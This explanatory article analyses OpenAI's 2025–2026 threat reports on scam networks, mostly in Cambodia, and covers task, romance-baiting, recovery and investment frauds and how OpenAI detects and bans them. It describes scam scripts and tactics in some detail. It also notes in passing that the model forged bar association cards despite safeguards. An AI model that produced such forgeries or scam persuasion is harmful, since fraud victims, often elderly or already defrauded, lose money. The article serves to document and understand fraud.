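# Scam operations in OpenAI's threat reports, 2025 to 2026

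## Scam compounds, types of scam and how OpenAI reports on them

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, bans users who turn its models to fraud. Since February 2025, its threat reports have described some of the fraud networks it has banned. The series began in February 2024 and also covers hacking and covert political propaganda. Most of the fraud networks described seem to have worked from Cambodia, and others from Myanmar and Nigeria. The reports on fraud are unusually detailed about an online scammer's working day because the scammers typed so much of it into ChatGPT. Outsiders can check only a little of what OpenAI says about these users.

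### Scam compounds and the crackdowns on them

A scam compound is a guarded site, often run by organised crime, where workers defraud people online. Many of the workers are victims of trafficking. ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, reports that thousands of foreigners do this work. Recruiters often lure them with false job offers, and their working conditions are close to slavery. Making trafficked people commit crimes is called forced criminality, and it means that some of the people called scammers in OpenAI's cases may be victims themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes users who kept records of workers' debts and fines and discussed escape attempts, but the company said it could not determine any individual's circumstances.

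OpenAI has pointed to public reporting on Chinese-led criminal groups in Cambodia to explain who runs the compounds. The two best-known suspects, Chen Zhi and Li Xiong, were Chinese businessmen who had also taken Cambodian citizenship. Both were alleged kingpins of the trade, and Cambodia arrested and extradited them in 2026.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in July 2026 that such scams caused losses of between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to ABC News. The story does not list the countries the estimate covers, and the gap of about $26 billion between the two figures suggests that the estimate is imprecise. Nobody seems to have a firm count of the workers, but Cambodian police detained nearly 30,000 suspects of 39 nationalities between July 2025 and 20 August 2026, so the workforce cannot be small.

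Those detentions resulted from a crackdown that began in July 2025. In March 2026 Cambodia's parliament passed a law with sentences of up to life in prison for online scam operations, and the government promised to close the centres by the end of April. In late August its anti-scam commission announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale operations. The commission said the authorities had by then investigated 793 suspected sites and raided 624.

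Ten weeks later, the commission's totals for sites and detained suspects were higher. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives totals up to October of 972 sites and 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention, compared with 3,477 suspects in August. Even measured against the larger August figure for sites, the authorities dealt with another 179 after, or just before, they declared the large ones gone. These may have been small operations. The commission's figures for foreigners sent home are harder to explain, because the total fell from 58,266 "rescued and deported" in August to 23,760 repatriated in November, even though the November figure covers a longer period. The two totals may cover different groups of people, but neither news report explains the difference.

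Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this because the government had not released a full list of the raided sites, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to head an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, told the Associated Press that there were credible signs of significant scamming and of continued recruitment from abroad. Michael Brosowski of Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese anti-trafficking charity, was more hopeful, saying that calls from trafficked people had dropped drastically but not stopped. His evidence is probably the best sign that some compounds closed. But apart from Chen and Li, hardly any of the well-connected people whom the United States has linked to the scams have been arrested, as The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) noted in October.

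Myanmar has had raids of its own. In October 2025 the army moved into KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border.

### The types of scam

Four kinds of fraud recur in OpenAI's cases. In a task scam, the victim takes a fake online job that offers generous pay for trivial work, such as writing reviews, and must then deposit money to withdraw "earnings" that do not exist. In romance baiting, which OpenAI also calls by its common name, "pig butchering", the scammer feigns a romantic relationship to draw the victim into a fake investment. An investment scam takes deposits for a fictitious firm or trading platform, with or without a romance. A recovery scam targets people who have already lost money to fraud and offers to recover it for a fee.

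These scams differ more in their stories than in how they work. The victim of a task scam sees a growing balance of earnings on a screen, and the victim of romance baiting sees trading profits. The recovery scammer invents a sum that lawyers have supposedly won back. In each case the money appears to be there already, and the scammer asks for a payment to release it. After each payment, the scammer can invent a reason for another. Because the methods are so similar, the categories blur in practice, and a group can switch between them without learning new skills. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its investigators routinely see scammers combine several types. The network in that case also ran fake gambling offers and posed as police officers demanding fines.

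### Ping, zing, sting

OpenAI describes all of these frauds with a three-stage framework, which it first set out in *Operation “Wrong Number”* (June 2025). Scammers contact a stranger (the *ping*), try to arouse emotion (the *zing*), and then extract money (the *sting*). In the case that gave rise to the framework, the ping was a text message offering high pay for liking social media posts. The zing consisted of cheerful messages about earnings and bonuses. For the sting, the scammers told a target to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and transfer it to an unnamed merchant.

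OpenAI has since broadened these definitions. In June 2025 the zing meant enthusiasm. By October OpenAI had added panic, to cover scams that threaten the victim with a loss, and had widened the sting to include valuable information as well as money. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, the zing is any strong emotion and can be in the same message as the ping.

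This scheme is broad enough to fit nearly every confidence trick, with or without AI, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise. The same report mentions swindlers who worked by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century. The scheme provides a common vocabulary for identifying the stage at which scammers used ChatGPT in each case, but it loses some detail. In February 2025, before it had the scheme, OpenAI broke one romance-baiting operation into six steps and one task scam into eight. Those longer lists show more about how a scammer moves someone from a first message to a bank transfer.

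### How a case reaches print

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, called "I2" inside the company, carries out the investigations. Its analysts, investigators and security engineers combine OpenAI's own tools with older investigative methods, according to the introduction to OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a recorded public talk. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, previously led threat intelligence at Meta. In a later talk, which OpenAI (2026) put online in June, Nimmo said that other teams train the models to refuse the most dangerous requests outright, while his team looks for abuse that the other systems have missed. He said it has specialists in scams, terrorism and child safety.

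Some cases begin with a tip. Meta provided one for the task scam in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), the February report where the scam cases start, and WhatsApp provided one for the July 2026 case. Luck helped in the June 2025 case, when the scammers texted what looked like random British phone numbers and one belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

OpenAI also shared its findings with other companies after banning the romance-baiting accounts described in its February 2025 report. Meta then traced related activity to what it called a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia". This attribution has stronger support than most in the series because a second company had examined its own data.

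OpenAI uses "disruption" to mean banning a network's accounts and, often, sharing information about them with other companies and the authorities, which does not necessarily stop the fraud. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that scammers, especially the large centres, very often try to start again with a few changes to avoid detection. A banned scam centre could also presumably switch to another company's model, where OpenAI cannot follow it. Nimmo has described a propaganda network that did this after falling silent for about ten weeks following its ban.

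OpenAI's write-ups usually have four headings. "Actor" covers who the users were and where they seem to have been. "Behavior" covers how the operation worked, on ChatGPT and elsewhere. "Completions", the term for a model's outputs, covers what the scammers got from ChatGPT. "Impact" covers what is known about the harm. The format varies. The October 2025 chapter on scams is organized by theme and discusses several networks together, so readers often cannot tell how large each one was. The July 2026 case has a section on signs of human trafficking but none on completions.

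### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI's investigators can read what a user typed or pasted into ChatGPT and what it replied. The company also holds data about the account. In propaganda and hacking cases, OpenAI has cited the hours when accounts were active, the language of the prompts and, once, the email address used to register an account. It has published much less of this detail about the scam networks.

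OpenAI sees both sides of some scam conversations because scammers who do not share a language with their victims use its models to translate the victims' messages as well as their own replies. These conversations include moments when a target becomes suspicious or asks for a refund. Investigators also search for the matching posts, advertisements and websites, and occasionally reply to the scammers.

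OpenAI cannot see payments, or chats on WhatsApp and Telegram that the scammers did not copy into ChatGPT. In the June 2025 case, the early messages on those apps appeared to be stock texts that were not generated with OpenAI's models. In its first romance-baiting case, OpenAI found mentions of individual transactions worth thousands of dollars. It could not establish whether anyone had made the payments, but it inferred from the conversations that at least some victims had lost money. A year later, OpenAI wrote that its main evidence on the scale of a fraud was the scammers' own inputs, which it could not verify. Some of those inputs were status reports on victims and their expected value. Workers under pressure to meet targets have reasons to inflate such reports, so figures based on them deserve more caution than transcripts of actual chats.

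The same limits explain why OpenAI uses "likely" and "very likely" so often. It has to infer where users are, and users can disguise their location; one group of scammers, apparently in Nigeria, asked ChatGPT how to do so. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI judged that the network "very likely" originated in Cambodia and was "likely" in or around Poipet, a town on the Thai border, so the company was more confident about the country than the town. But it attaches no percentages to these words in its scam cases and seldom gives the evidence behind them, so readers can do little more than rank the judgments.

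Even a complete record of prompts would not always show which ones were abusive. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), uses the term "gray zone" for prompts and outputs that may be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT to translate the sentence "My uncle's advice made me a good profit this month" into English. This could be family news or the point at which a romance scammer introduces a fake investment. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to millions of honest people but would only inconvenience scammers.

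*Scam operations* (2025), the scam chapter of OpenAI's October report, shows that scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks like translation, which honest users also request. OpenAI therefore judges patterns of behaviour over many exchanges. In the June 2025 case, for instance, the names of the same supposed employers recurred across conversations, which no single translation request would have revealed. This method can miss a careful scammer or lead OpenAI to ban an honest translator, and the scam cases include no rate for either error. Any estimate of how often people use ChatGPT for fraud depends on how OpenAI sorts these requests.

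### The published cases

| Month | Apparent origin | Scam type |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Cambodia | Romance baiting |
| February 2025 | Cambodia | Task scam |
| June 2025 | Cambodia | Task scam |
| October 2025 | Cambodia (several networks) | Investment scam |
| October 2025 | Nigeria | Investment scam |
| October 2025 | Myanmar | Not specified |
| February 2026 | Cambodia | Romance and task scam combined |
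| February 2026 | Cambodia | Recovery scam |
| July 2026 | Cambodia | Investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation |

The July 2026 case appears to be the latest scam case OpenAI has reported. OpenAI has since published reports on propaganda. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers one from August, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers one from October.

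## Task and romance scams run from Cambodia

Between February 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI published four cases of task and romance scams that appeared to come from Cambodia. The networks differed in how much of their work they used OpenAI's models for, and the most recent, Operation "Date Bait", used them for the largest share.

### Fake reviews for luxury brands

The tip from Meta led OpenAI to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to translate short messages between Urdu and English. The scam targeted people looking for remote work. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) does not say which side spoke Urdu, but it may have been the scammers, since the only salary the report quotes is in dollars.

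The scammers posed as "recruiters", who posted the job adverts, and "mentors", who taught the new workers what to do and accounted for more of the messages. Occasionally the scammers also had ChatGPT proofread websites that imitated luxury design, fashion and travel brands, which gave the mentors a plausible employer to name.

From the prompts and the model's replies, OpenAI pieced together how the scam usually went:

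1. A recruiter advertises remote work on an online forum. One typical offer was $300 a day, plus bonuses, for a few hours' work.
2. A mentor gets in touch through a messaging app, claims to work for one of the luxury brands and explains the job, which is to give the brand five-star reviews on its own website.
3. If the target seems uneasy, the mentor points out that the company is long established. Some mentors said they had once fallen for a scam themselves, but that this job was safe.
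4. Training follows, usually on Telegram. The target receives a "training account" and files 25 to 35 reviews a day, while the earnings on the account climb quickly.
5. The mentor offers a "special" or "ultimate" review with a bigger bonus, and tells the target how rare and lucky this is.
6. Once the balance is high enough, the mentor explains that the target must pay an "activation fee" to withdraw it. If necessary, the target should borrow from friends or family.
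7. Anyone who hesitates gets increasingly aggressive messages, with comparisons to more efficient workers and warnings that the earnings will be lost.
8. Anyone who pays gets excuses, and often a request for more money.

The reviews were worthless to the scammers, but they gave the target a reason to believe the balance was real. OpenAI doesn't say how much the activation fee was. As a hypothetical example, a target might have "earned" $3,000 in ten days and be told that paying $200 will release it. The fee looks small next to the balance, and refusing to pay means accepting that ten days of work were for nothing.

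The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, and a person decided what to say. OpenAI judged that few of the people contacted paid, because many targets were openly sceptical and mentors sometimes asked in their messages why a target had stopped replying. Some conversations and online reports suggested that at least a few people did pay, but OpenAI did not publish the number of victims or the amount they lost. The scammers may not have needed a high success rate, since each approach cost them very little.

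### Operation "Wrong Number"

The network that texted an OpenAI investigator in 2025 worked in more languages, which OpenAI lists as English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. Its operators wrote in Chinese and used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages between Chinese and the target's language. OpenAI's website summary says the network targeted people in the UK, where the random text messages went. It probably also targeted people in East Africa and the Caribbean, or emigrants from there, since few scammers would need Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole to target people in the UK.

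The scammers moved people who answered the text message to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. Some conversations also mentioned BonChat, a less well-known messaging app. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) explains that moving people between apps makes the fraud harder to detect, because each company sees only a small part of it.

The advertised pay was a warning sign. The fake employers offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, but OpenAI's investigators found sellers on online marketplaces charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, or under one cent each. The network was therefore offering more than 500 times the going price.

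Once people had joined, the operators worked to keep them enthusiastic. They showed some members a running total of earnings and sent others a small real payment. They urged members to recruit more people and sometimes suggested hosting dinners. At least once, a user had ChatGPT write a group conversation in which invented members discussed their earnings, apparently to impress the real members.

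Soon after joining, some newcomers had to pay a deposit of up to several hundred dollars. Others had to pay a "handling fee" on their investments, or buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant" on the promise of a later refund. The £20 transfer in OpenAI's example was of this last kind. Although the sum was small, a victim who has bought and sent cryptocurrency once can do it again with a larger amount.

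OpenAI's own evidence of harm was chats in which "employees" demanded refunds, and complaints elsewhere online. The investigators also found users who appeared genuine defending the companies on social media. Because such schemes pay early members small sums to keep them loyal, this support suggests the tactic was working.

#### Meta's account of the same network

In August 2025, Meta announced that it, WhatsApp and OpenAI had disrupted scams linked to a criminal scam centre in Cambodia. This is almost certainly the "Wrong Number" network, though Meta did not use that name. Meta cited OpenAI's reporting and described the same route, from a text message written with ChatGPT to WhatsApp and then Telegram. It also mentioned payments for fake likes and a pyramid scheme for renting out scooters, and one of the two employers OpenAI had named was a scooter company.

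Meta's statement somewhat strengthens the case for Cambodia because Meta says it made the link itself, but it did not explain how or give the size of the network. The 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts in the same announcement are the total that WhatsApp banned for links to scam centres in the first half of 2025.

#### The scooter company

Outsiders have documented much more harm than OpenAI could. Lightning Shared Scooter Co, or LSSC, was one of the employers named repeatedly in the ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI did not verify what LSSC was, but found that Chinese-speaking users, probably in Cambodia, were generating messages in its name. In the same month as OpenAI's report, the BC Securities Commission, a Canadian provincial regulator, added the company to its list of investment warnings. The entry, *Lightning Shared Scooter Co., Ltd* (2025), lists seven websites and several business names,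 and states that the company was not registered.

The journalist Hassan Isilow joined LSSC undercover and interviewed people who had lost money. His article, *How a fake scooter company used AI to defraud African migrants* (Isilow, 2025), reports that members paid between $960 and $125,000 for scooters supposedly located in Asian cities. Every weekday they opened an app and pressed "run" to rent them out, and a day's earnings appeared in their accounts. The scooters did not exist, and LSSC was a Ponzi scheme that paid withdrawals out of newer members' deposits. It also gave members a commission of 17 to 20 percent for recruiting others. The company used BonChat, and members held a networking dinner in Kampala in July 2025, both of which correspond to details in OpenAI's account.

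Esther Ashukuru, who lives in Goma in the Democratic Republic of Congo, persuaded her husband to invest $10,000 from the sale of their land in LSSC. In June 2025 they withdrew $6,000, then reinvested it when LSSC announced a promotion. About three weeks later, their next withdrawal stalled. A manager known only as François told them to deposit another 10 percent of their investment to verify the account. They paid, and LSSC kept the money and blocked their withdrawals. The verification deposit works like the fake-review scam's activation fee, but the people charged it have far more to lose.

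Nobody has a reliable total for the losses. The Watonga Republican's *Pyramid Scheme Dressed as Scooter Investment* cites complaints to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, from 20 US states and three Canadian provinces by 22 August 2025, with losses of $1,000 to $55,000. Police in Salinas, California, told local television that several victims had together lost nearly $250,000. Isilow gives estimates in the tens of millions for the whole scheme. If all 50,000 users claimed on LSSC's website had paid the lowest entry price, the total would be $48 million, but fraudsters have an incentive to exaggerate their user numbers.

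The evidence of AI use in Isilow's article is weaker than the title suggests. The main example of a supposed deepfake is a video in which Sean Spicer, a former White House press secretary, praises LSSC. By Isilow's account, it appears to be a real recording that someone ordered through Cameo, a service that sells personal greetings from celebrities. A more interesting example is "Mia", an assistant in LSSC's chat groups who replied almost instantly in English, Swahili and French. One member thought she was not human, and she may have been a chatbot, but nothing connects her to the accounts OpenAI banned.

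These losses show that LSSC, a company in whose name the network wrote, did serious damage, but not how much of the money went to the people using ChatGPT. Those people may have run LSSC or only handled some of its messages. LSSC outlasted the ban and was still holding events and opening a US office in July, after OpenAI had published its report. In mid-August, François told members that their funds were frozen until March 2027 and recommended a different platform, which also asked for deposits.

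### Romance baiting and golf

Meta disclosed OpenAI's first romance-baiting case three months before OpenAI wrote about it. Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) mentions approaches in Japanese and Chinese. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) adds that the scammers used some English, and describes the targets more fully, as men who seemed from their profiles to be over 40, many of them in medical professions.

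A year later OpenAI described the targets as American men in their 40s. The original account, which is safer to use, does not support this narrower description, because it gave their age as "over 40" and Japanese was one of the network's main languages.

The scammers first contacted the men publicly, by replying to their posts on Facebook, X and Instagram from accounts with profile pictures of young women. ChatGPT wrote the replies, which often ended with a question to invite an answer. They were most often about golf and occasionally about politics. OpenAI judged that at least some of the pictures were of real models or influencers; accounts on Facebook and X both used photos of the same American fashion influencer.

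If a man responded, the conversation seems to have moved to direct messages. Within days the "woman" suggested a more secure messaging app. She might say she distrusted social media or was about to travel somewhere without access to it. The messages then became more affectionate, and when the man asked for photos, she made excuses.

Most of the network's requests were for translation between Chinese and the target's language. Sometimes the scammers asked for more, such as a reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. They gave the model her biography, with a name, education, job, home and hobbies, and usually mentioned that she dabbled in online investment. This set up the next stage, in which she boasted of a large profit from foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, often credited a relative who worked in finance, and offered to guide the man through the same investment.

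In the final stage, he put money into a trading app, and the scammers told him his investment was doing well. Whenever he tried to withdraw money, they gave a reason he could not, such as an unpaid fee. Meta says scammers in this type of scheme may allow small withdrawals at first to build trust, but OpenAI did not report seeing that in this case.

OpenAI mostly documented failed attempts. Some men called the conversation a scam or told the "woman" to leave them alone, and some of the public comments got no response. The scams may have failed partly because the scammers often replied to posts that were months or even years old. The only sign of success was talk of large payments in some chats, which OpenAI could not confirm.

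### Operation "Date Bait"

The network that OpenAI described in February 2026 combined a romance scam with a task scam. It targeted young Indonesian men through paid social media adverts for an expensive dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". The scammers used ChatGPT to write the text of the adverts, and chose keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to find men with a taste for luxury.

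A man who clicked on an advert reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked him to choose from a menu of women and types of relationship, then sent him to Telegram. The network could run this chatbot because it included an API customer, who could connect software to OpenAI's models and send requests automatically. Users of the other accounts typed their requests into ChatGPT.

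On Telegram, the scam used both automated messages and human operators. The receptionist became more explicit and invited the man to join a dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he saw profiles of supposedly available women and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their bonuses and prizes. Then a "mentor" took over, as in the fake-review scam, and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of "missions".

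Each mission cost the victim more than the one before. He might have to buy a VIP card, support a "chosen girl" in a competition or pay a hotel deposit. The scammers then invented a settlement or verification charge to extract one last, larger payment, which they called the "kill". They used ChatGPT to help produce daily reports that listed each victim's status, the staff assigned to him and the scammers' estimate of his "kill" value. When a victim had sent as much as he could, the scammers blocked him on Telegram and marked the case as closed.

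The network also used ChatGPT to analyse the accounts, track the performance of departments with names like "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team", and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A few users identified themselves as scam workers in Cambodia, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

#### How many victims, and how much money

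OpenAI begins its account by describing a scam "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", a claim Reuters (2026) repeated and attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI is more careful when it discusses the impact two pages later, writing that the scammers' inputs suggested they might be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but that it could not verify this.

A target is anyone the scammers are talking to, and many targets never pay, so hundreds of conversations do not prove that there were hundreds of victims. OpenAI may have based the stronger claim on the daily reports, but it published no count from them, so its evidence supports only the later, more cautious wording.

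One of OpenAI's dollar figures is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI reproduced a letter telling a victim to pay Rp 20,500,000 to correct an invented data-processing error, and converted this to $12,000. The exchange rate at the time was roughly 16,000 to 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, which makes the demand worth about $1,200, so somebody probably added a zero. The lower figure also fits the rest of the case better, because a single payment of $12,000 could have exceeded the network's claimed daily takings. If OpenAI converted the daily takings in the same way, they would also be ten times too high, but it did not publish the rupiah amounts.

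The letter promised the victim a 35 percent "bonus" of Rp 39,860,000, nearly twice what he was being told to pay. A bonus of that size implies a base of about Rp 114 million (close to $7,000), which may be the balance he thought he had.

### From translation to partial automation

In the two networks from February 2025, workers had to copy each message into ChatGPT, read the result and paste an answer into another app. This let them defraud people whose language they did not speak, but they still had to spend time on every conversation. "Date Bait" automated some of that work with a chatbot that could greet many men at once and pass only the interested ones to human workers, who then had more time for the people most likely to pay.

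Four cases that OpenAI chose to publish cannot establish a trend, and they probably involve different groups. OpenAI called the mix of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual. It also thought targeted adverts were a key reason "Date Bait" attracted people, and such adverts do not depend on AI.

The software automated only the greeting and part of the flirting on Telegram. Human mentors, with ChatGPT's help, still pressed the victims for money. Perhaps the scammers did not trust a chatbot with that part of the conversation because a clumsy answer could lose them a payment.

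## Investment, recovery and mixed fraud in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria

OpenAI's October 2025 chapter on scams covers networks it had banned in the previous three months. Some, in Cambodia and Nigeria, set up websites and bought online adverts for investment firms that did not exist. They used social media accounts, which OpenAI thought were probably fake, to pose as trading experts and invite people into private messaging groups, where they promised large profits at no risk and asked for payments into fake trading platforms. They used OpenAI's models mainly to write and translate messages, produce text for their websites and social media accounts, and do basic research.

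### Invented experts and a staged conversation

Scammers in one network, probably in Cambodia, had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of investment experts and of people who supposedly worked for the trading firms. They then asked for social media messages in those characters' voices. When targets answered, the scammers often pasted the replies into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation in character. The fake-review scammers of February 2025 had used the model mostly as a translator, but this network also used it to help persuade targets. The biographies may also have let several workers play the same expert without contradicting each other.

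Another network, also probably in Cambodia, began its scams with text messages, which it wrote with ChatGPT and sent in bulk to American phone numbers. As in June, one of the texts reached an OpenAI investigator. They invited people to join WhatsApp groups with names similar to that of a legitimate investment firm.

The investigator then received a series of messages that showed what a newcomer to these groups would see. About half a dozen accounts were soon discussing investments. One played the expert, and the others played investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had made up the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Eventually the expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too. The less confident investors were probably included to raise doubts a newcomer might have, so that the others could answer them.

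OpenAI's evidence is unusually good here because the company could apparently compare the messages on its investigator's phone with the text the scammers had given ChatGPT to translate. But it published nothing on how many other people joined the groups or paid.

After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told people that a competitor had falsely reported them. One of these messages reached the investigator, so the network could still reach some of its contacts after the ban.

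Some of the Cambodian networks also tried to make their messages look less like AI writing, so targets cannot rely on a message's style to identify a scammer. OpenAI suggested that the networks were reacting to earlier bans or to online discussion of the signs of AI writing.

### The Nigerian operation

OpenAI judged that one investment scam "very likely" came from Nigeria, a more confident judgment than the "likely" it gave the two Cambodian networks. The scammers asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media adverts to reach wealthy people in Latin America. They also wanted to hide their location and avoid the platforms' restrictions. They had the model check draft adverts against a platform's published rules, which an honest advertiser might well do too.

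OpenAI does not report what advice the model gave, whether the adverts ran or whether anyone paid. It also does not quote any of the adverts or name a fake firm. It says the scammers it bans range from individuals to organised crime groups, but does not say where the Nigerian scammers fit in that range.

OpenAI has published little else about fraud from Nigeria, but it has written six case studies of Cambodian networks. Even the shortest describes how the scam worked from first contact to payment. The imbalance may reflect the tips OpenAI receives and the cases it chooses to write up more than how often Nigerian scammers use ChatGPT.

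Outside evidence does little to fill the gap. The Record's *OpenAI*, a news story about the July 2026 case, mentions an INTERPOL survey of 36 member states, which found that more than half of cybercrime in Africa now uses AI in some way. That figure seems to be based on what police forces believe, and the story doesn't break it down by country or AI model. The story's only detailed example is from Uganda, where scammers used a public figure's image to promote a fraudulent investment, causing losses of more than $2 million.

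### The Myanmar centre

The October chapter also describes a scam centre that OpenAI judged "highly likely" to be in Myanmar. OpenAI does not specify the type of scam, but reports that staff used ChatGPT to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, allocate desks and dormitory places, and manage the accounts.

The dormitories suggest that workers lived on or near the site, as they do in scam compounds. But many legitimate employers also house their staff, and OpenAI did not mention trafficking in this case. Some operators asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online fraud. They might have been workers afraid of arrest or managers weighing the risk.

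The centre made the kinds of requests to ChatGPT that any business with a large staff might make. These requests are harmless in themselves, but investigators can learn more from them about how a centre is organised than from a worker's chats with a victim. Operation "Date Bait" left similar records of its departments, and the Poipet network's paperwork is the most revealing that OpenAI has described.

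### Operation "False Witness"

The network that OpenAI named "False Witness" in February 2026 ran a recovery scam. OpenAI judged that it very likely came from Cambodia. For background on the criminal groups there, the company cited Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025), an investigation of slavery and torture in the country's compounds. The investigation came out eight months before OpenAI's account and supports the background on those groups more than the attribution of this scam to Cambodia.

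The scammers used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms, and some of it appeared in social media posts and adverts for recovery services. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms had state licences. Some of their street addresses did not seem to exist, and the firms told clients to contact their lawyers through messaging apps. Some "attorneys" worked for several firms. The lawyers' portraits seemed to be AI-generated or taken from social media.

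One website imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online fraud. Visitors who clicked on "file a complaint" reached a Telegram account that also impersonated IC3. Most people who look for IC3 have just lost money or nearly done so, which made the site an efficient way to find targets.

The scammers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide and does not recover money for fraud victims. They also promised not to charge anything until they had recovered all of a victim's money. They demanded a 15% "service fee" before they would hand the money over, and could appear to keep their promise by announcing that they had already recovered it. They also charged consultation fees and deposits to activate an account. They gave instructions for paying in cryptocurrency and asked for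 screenshots as proof.

Translation was again the most common use of ChatGPT, sometimes with a request for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. Some of the accounts also used OpenAI's models to forge attorney registration records and bar association membership cards, including one supposedly from the New York State Bar Association. Membership is voluntary, so even a real card would not prove that someone could practise law, though few victims would know this. OpenAI does not explain how the request for the card got past its safeguards.

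The scammers also wrote fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help. The agreements may have done more harm than the forged cards, because a relative or a real lawyer could have stopped the next payment.

#### The FBI's warnings

OpenAI wrote that the FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers had impersonated had issued public alerts "about this scam". Such outside support is rare in the series, but the FBI's alert confirms only that this type of scam exists, which is less than OpenAI's wording suggests. The alert describes fictitious law firms that approach victims of cryptocurrency fraud, particularly the elderly. Several of its warning signs match OpenAI's account, including the impersonation of real lawyers, false links to government bodies and demands for cryptocurrency. It does not name a network or country, or mention ChatGPT or AI, so it does not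 confirm who ran "False Witness" or where they were.

The FBI issued the alert on 13 August 2025, updating a warning from June 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Shares Tips to Spot Fake Lawyer Schemes Targeting Crypto Scam Victims*. In the 2024 warning, the FBI said cryptocurrency scam victims had reported losing more than $9.9 million to fake law firms between February 2023 and February 2024. The scam was therefore well established three years before OpenAI described this version of it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much "False Witness" itself took. The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

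The fake complaint site also had precedents. Between December 2023 and February 2025, the FBI received more than 100 reports of people impersonating IC3 (FBI, 2025), and in September 2025 it warned the public about copies of the centre's website (FBI, 2025). A later FBI alert described a copy that asked visitors only for their name, contact details, type of scam and estimated loss. With those answers, a scammer would know whom to call and roughly how much to ask for. AI-generated videos of a senior FBI official promoted that site, but OpenAI did not report this tactic in "False Witness".

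The alerts also suggest how recovery scammers find some of their victims. In August 2025 the FBI warned about supposed lawyers who knew the exact dates and amounts of a victim's earlier transfers. These details most likely come from the first group of scammers, who may sell their records or run the second fraud themselves. In another variant, a victim who threatens to report a scam to the FBI later hears from a fake FBI agent. OpenAI did not say whether the "False Witness" scammers had such information. They may not have needed it, since their adverts and fake complaint site could attract victims.

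### The Poipet network

OpenAI's July 2026 case, which began with a lead from WhatsApp, is its clearest example of one network committing several types of fraud. Some operators used dating personas to win people's trust before offering them investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others held long romantic conversations under false identities, or claimed to represent gambling platforms and offered fake bonuses and winnings. Others posed as police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes.

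The network used ChatGPT to make images of forged documents to suit these stories. OpenAI lists passports, legal notices, share purchase confirmations and gambling platform screens, and shows a fake cryptocurrency trading page. The operators told some targets to keep the conversation secret and urged others to act before a fictitious bonus expired. Whatever the story, the target had to pay a deposit, an activation fee or a fine, then send a screenshot or account details as proof of payment.

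OpenAI describes the accounts as a coordinated network whose users all showed the same pattern of deception, but it does not explain how it linked them. Separate gangs in one building might leave similar traces. Users also produced internal announcements and staff records with ChatGPT, which makes a single employer more likely, but OpenAI does not say whether these documents covered workers on every type of scam.

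Poipet was already notorious for scam compounds. AsiaNews (2026) reports that in December and January, at the height of the government's crackdown, Cambodia's gambling regulator approved licences for 16 casinos directly linked to known scam centres. One was in Poipet, but OpenAI does not connect the network it banned to any casino.

OpenAI does not know how much money the network took. The scammers' messages suggest they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these claims.

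#### Signs of forced criminality

Some users in the network created social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, which presumably involved sending messages to strangers. The adverts promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. The Record reports that they were for people in India, a detail that is not in the text of OpenAI's account.

Other users kept records of workers' debts, loan repayments, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Such records are consistent with debt bondage, in which people have to work off a debt that their employer controls. A hypothetical worker who owes $2,000 and repays $300 a month would clear the debt in seven months. If the employer adds $200 a month in fines, it would take 20 months. The employer can also raise the fines whenever the worker gets close to paying off the debt.

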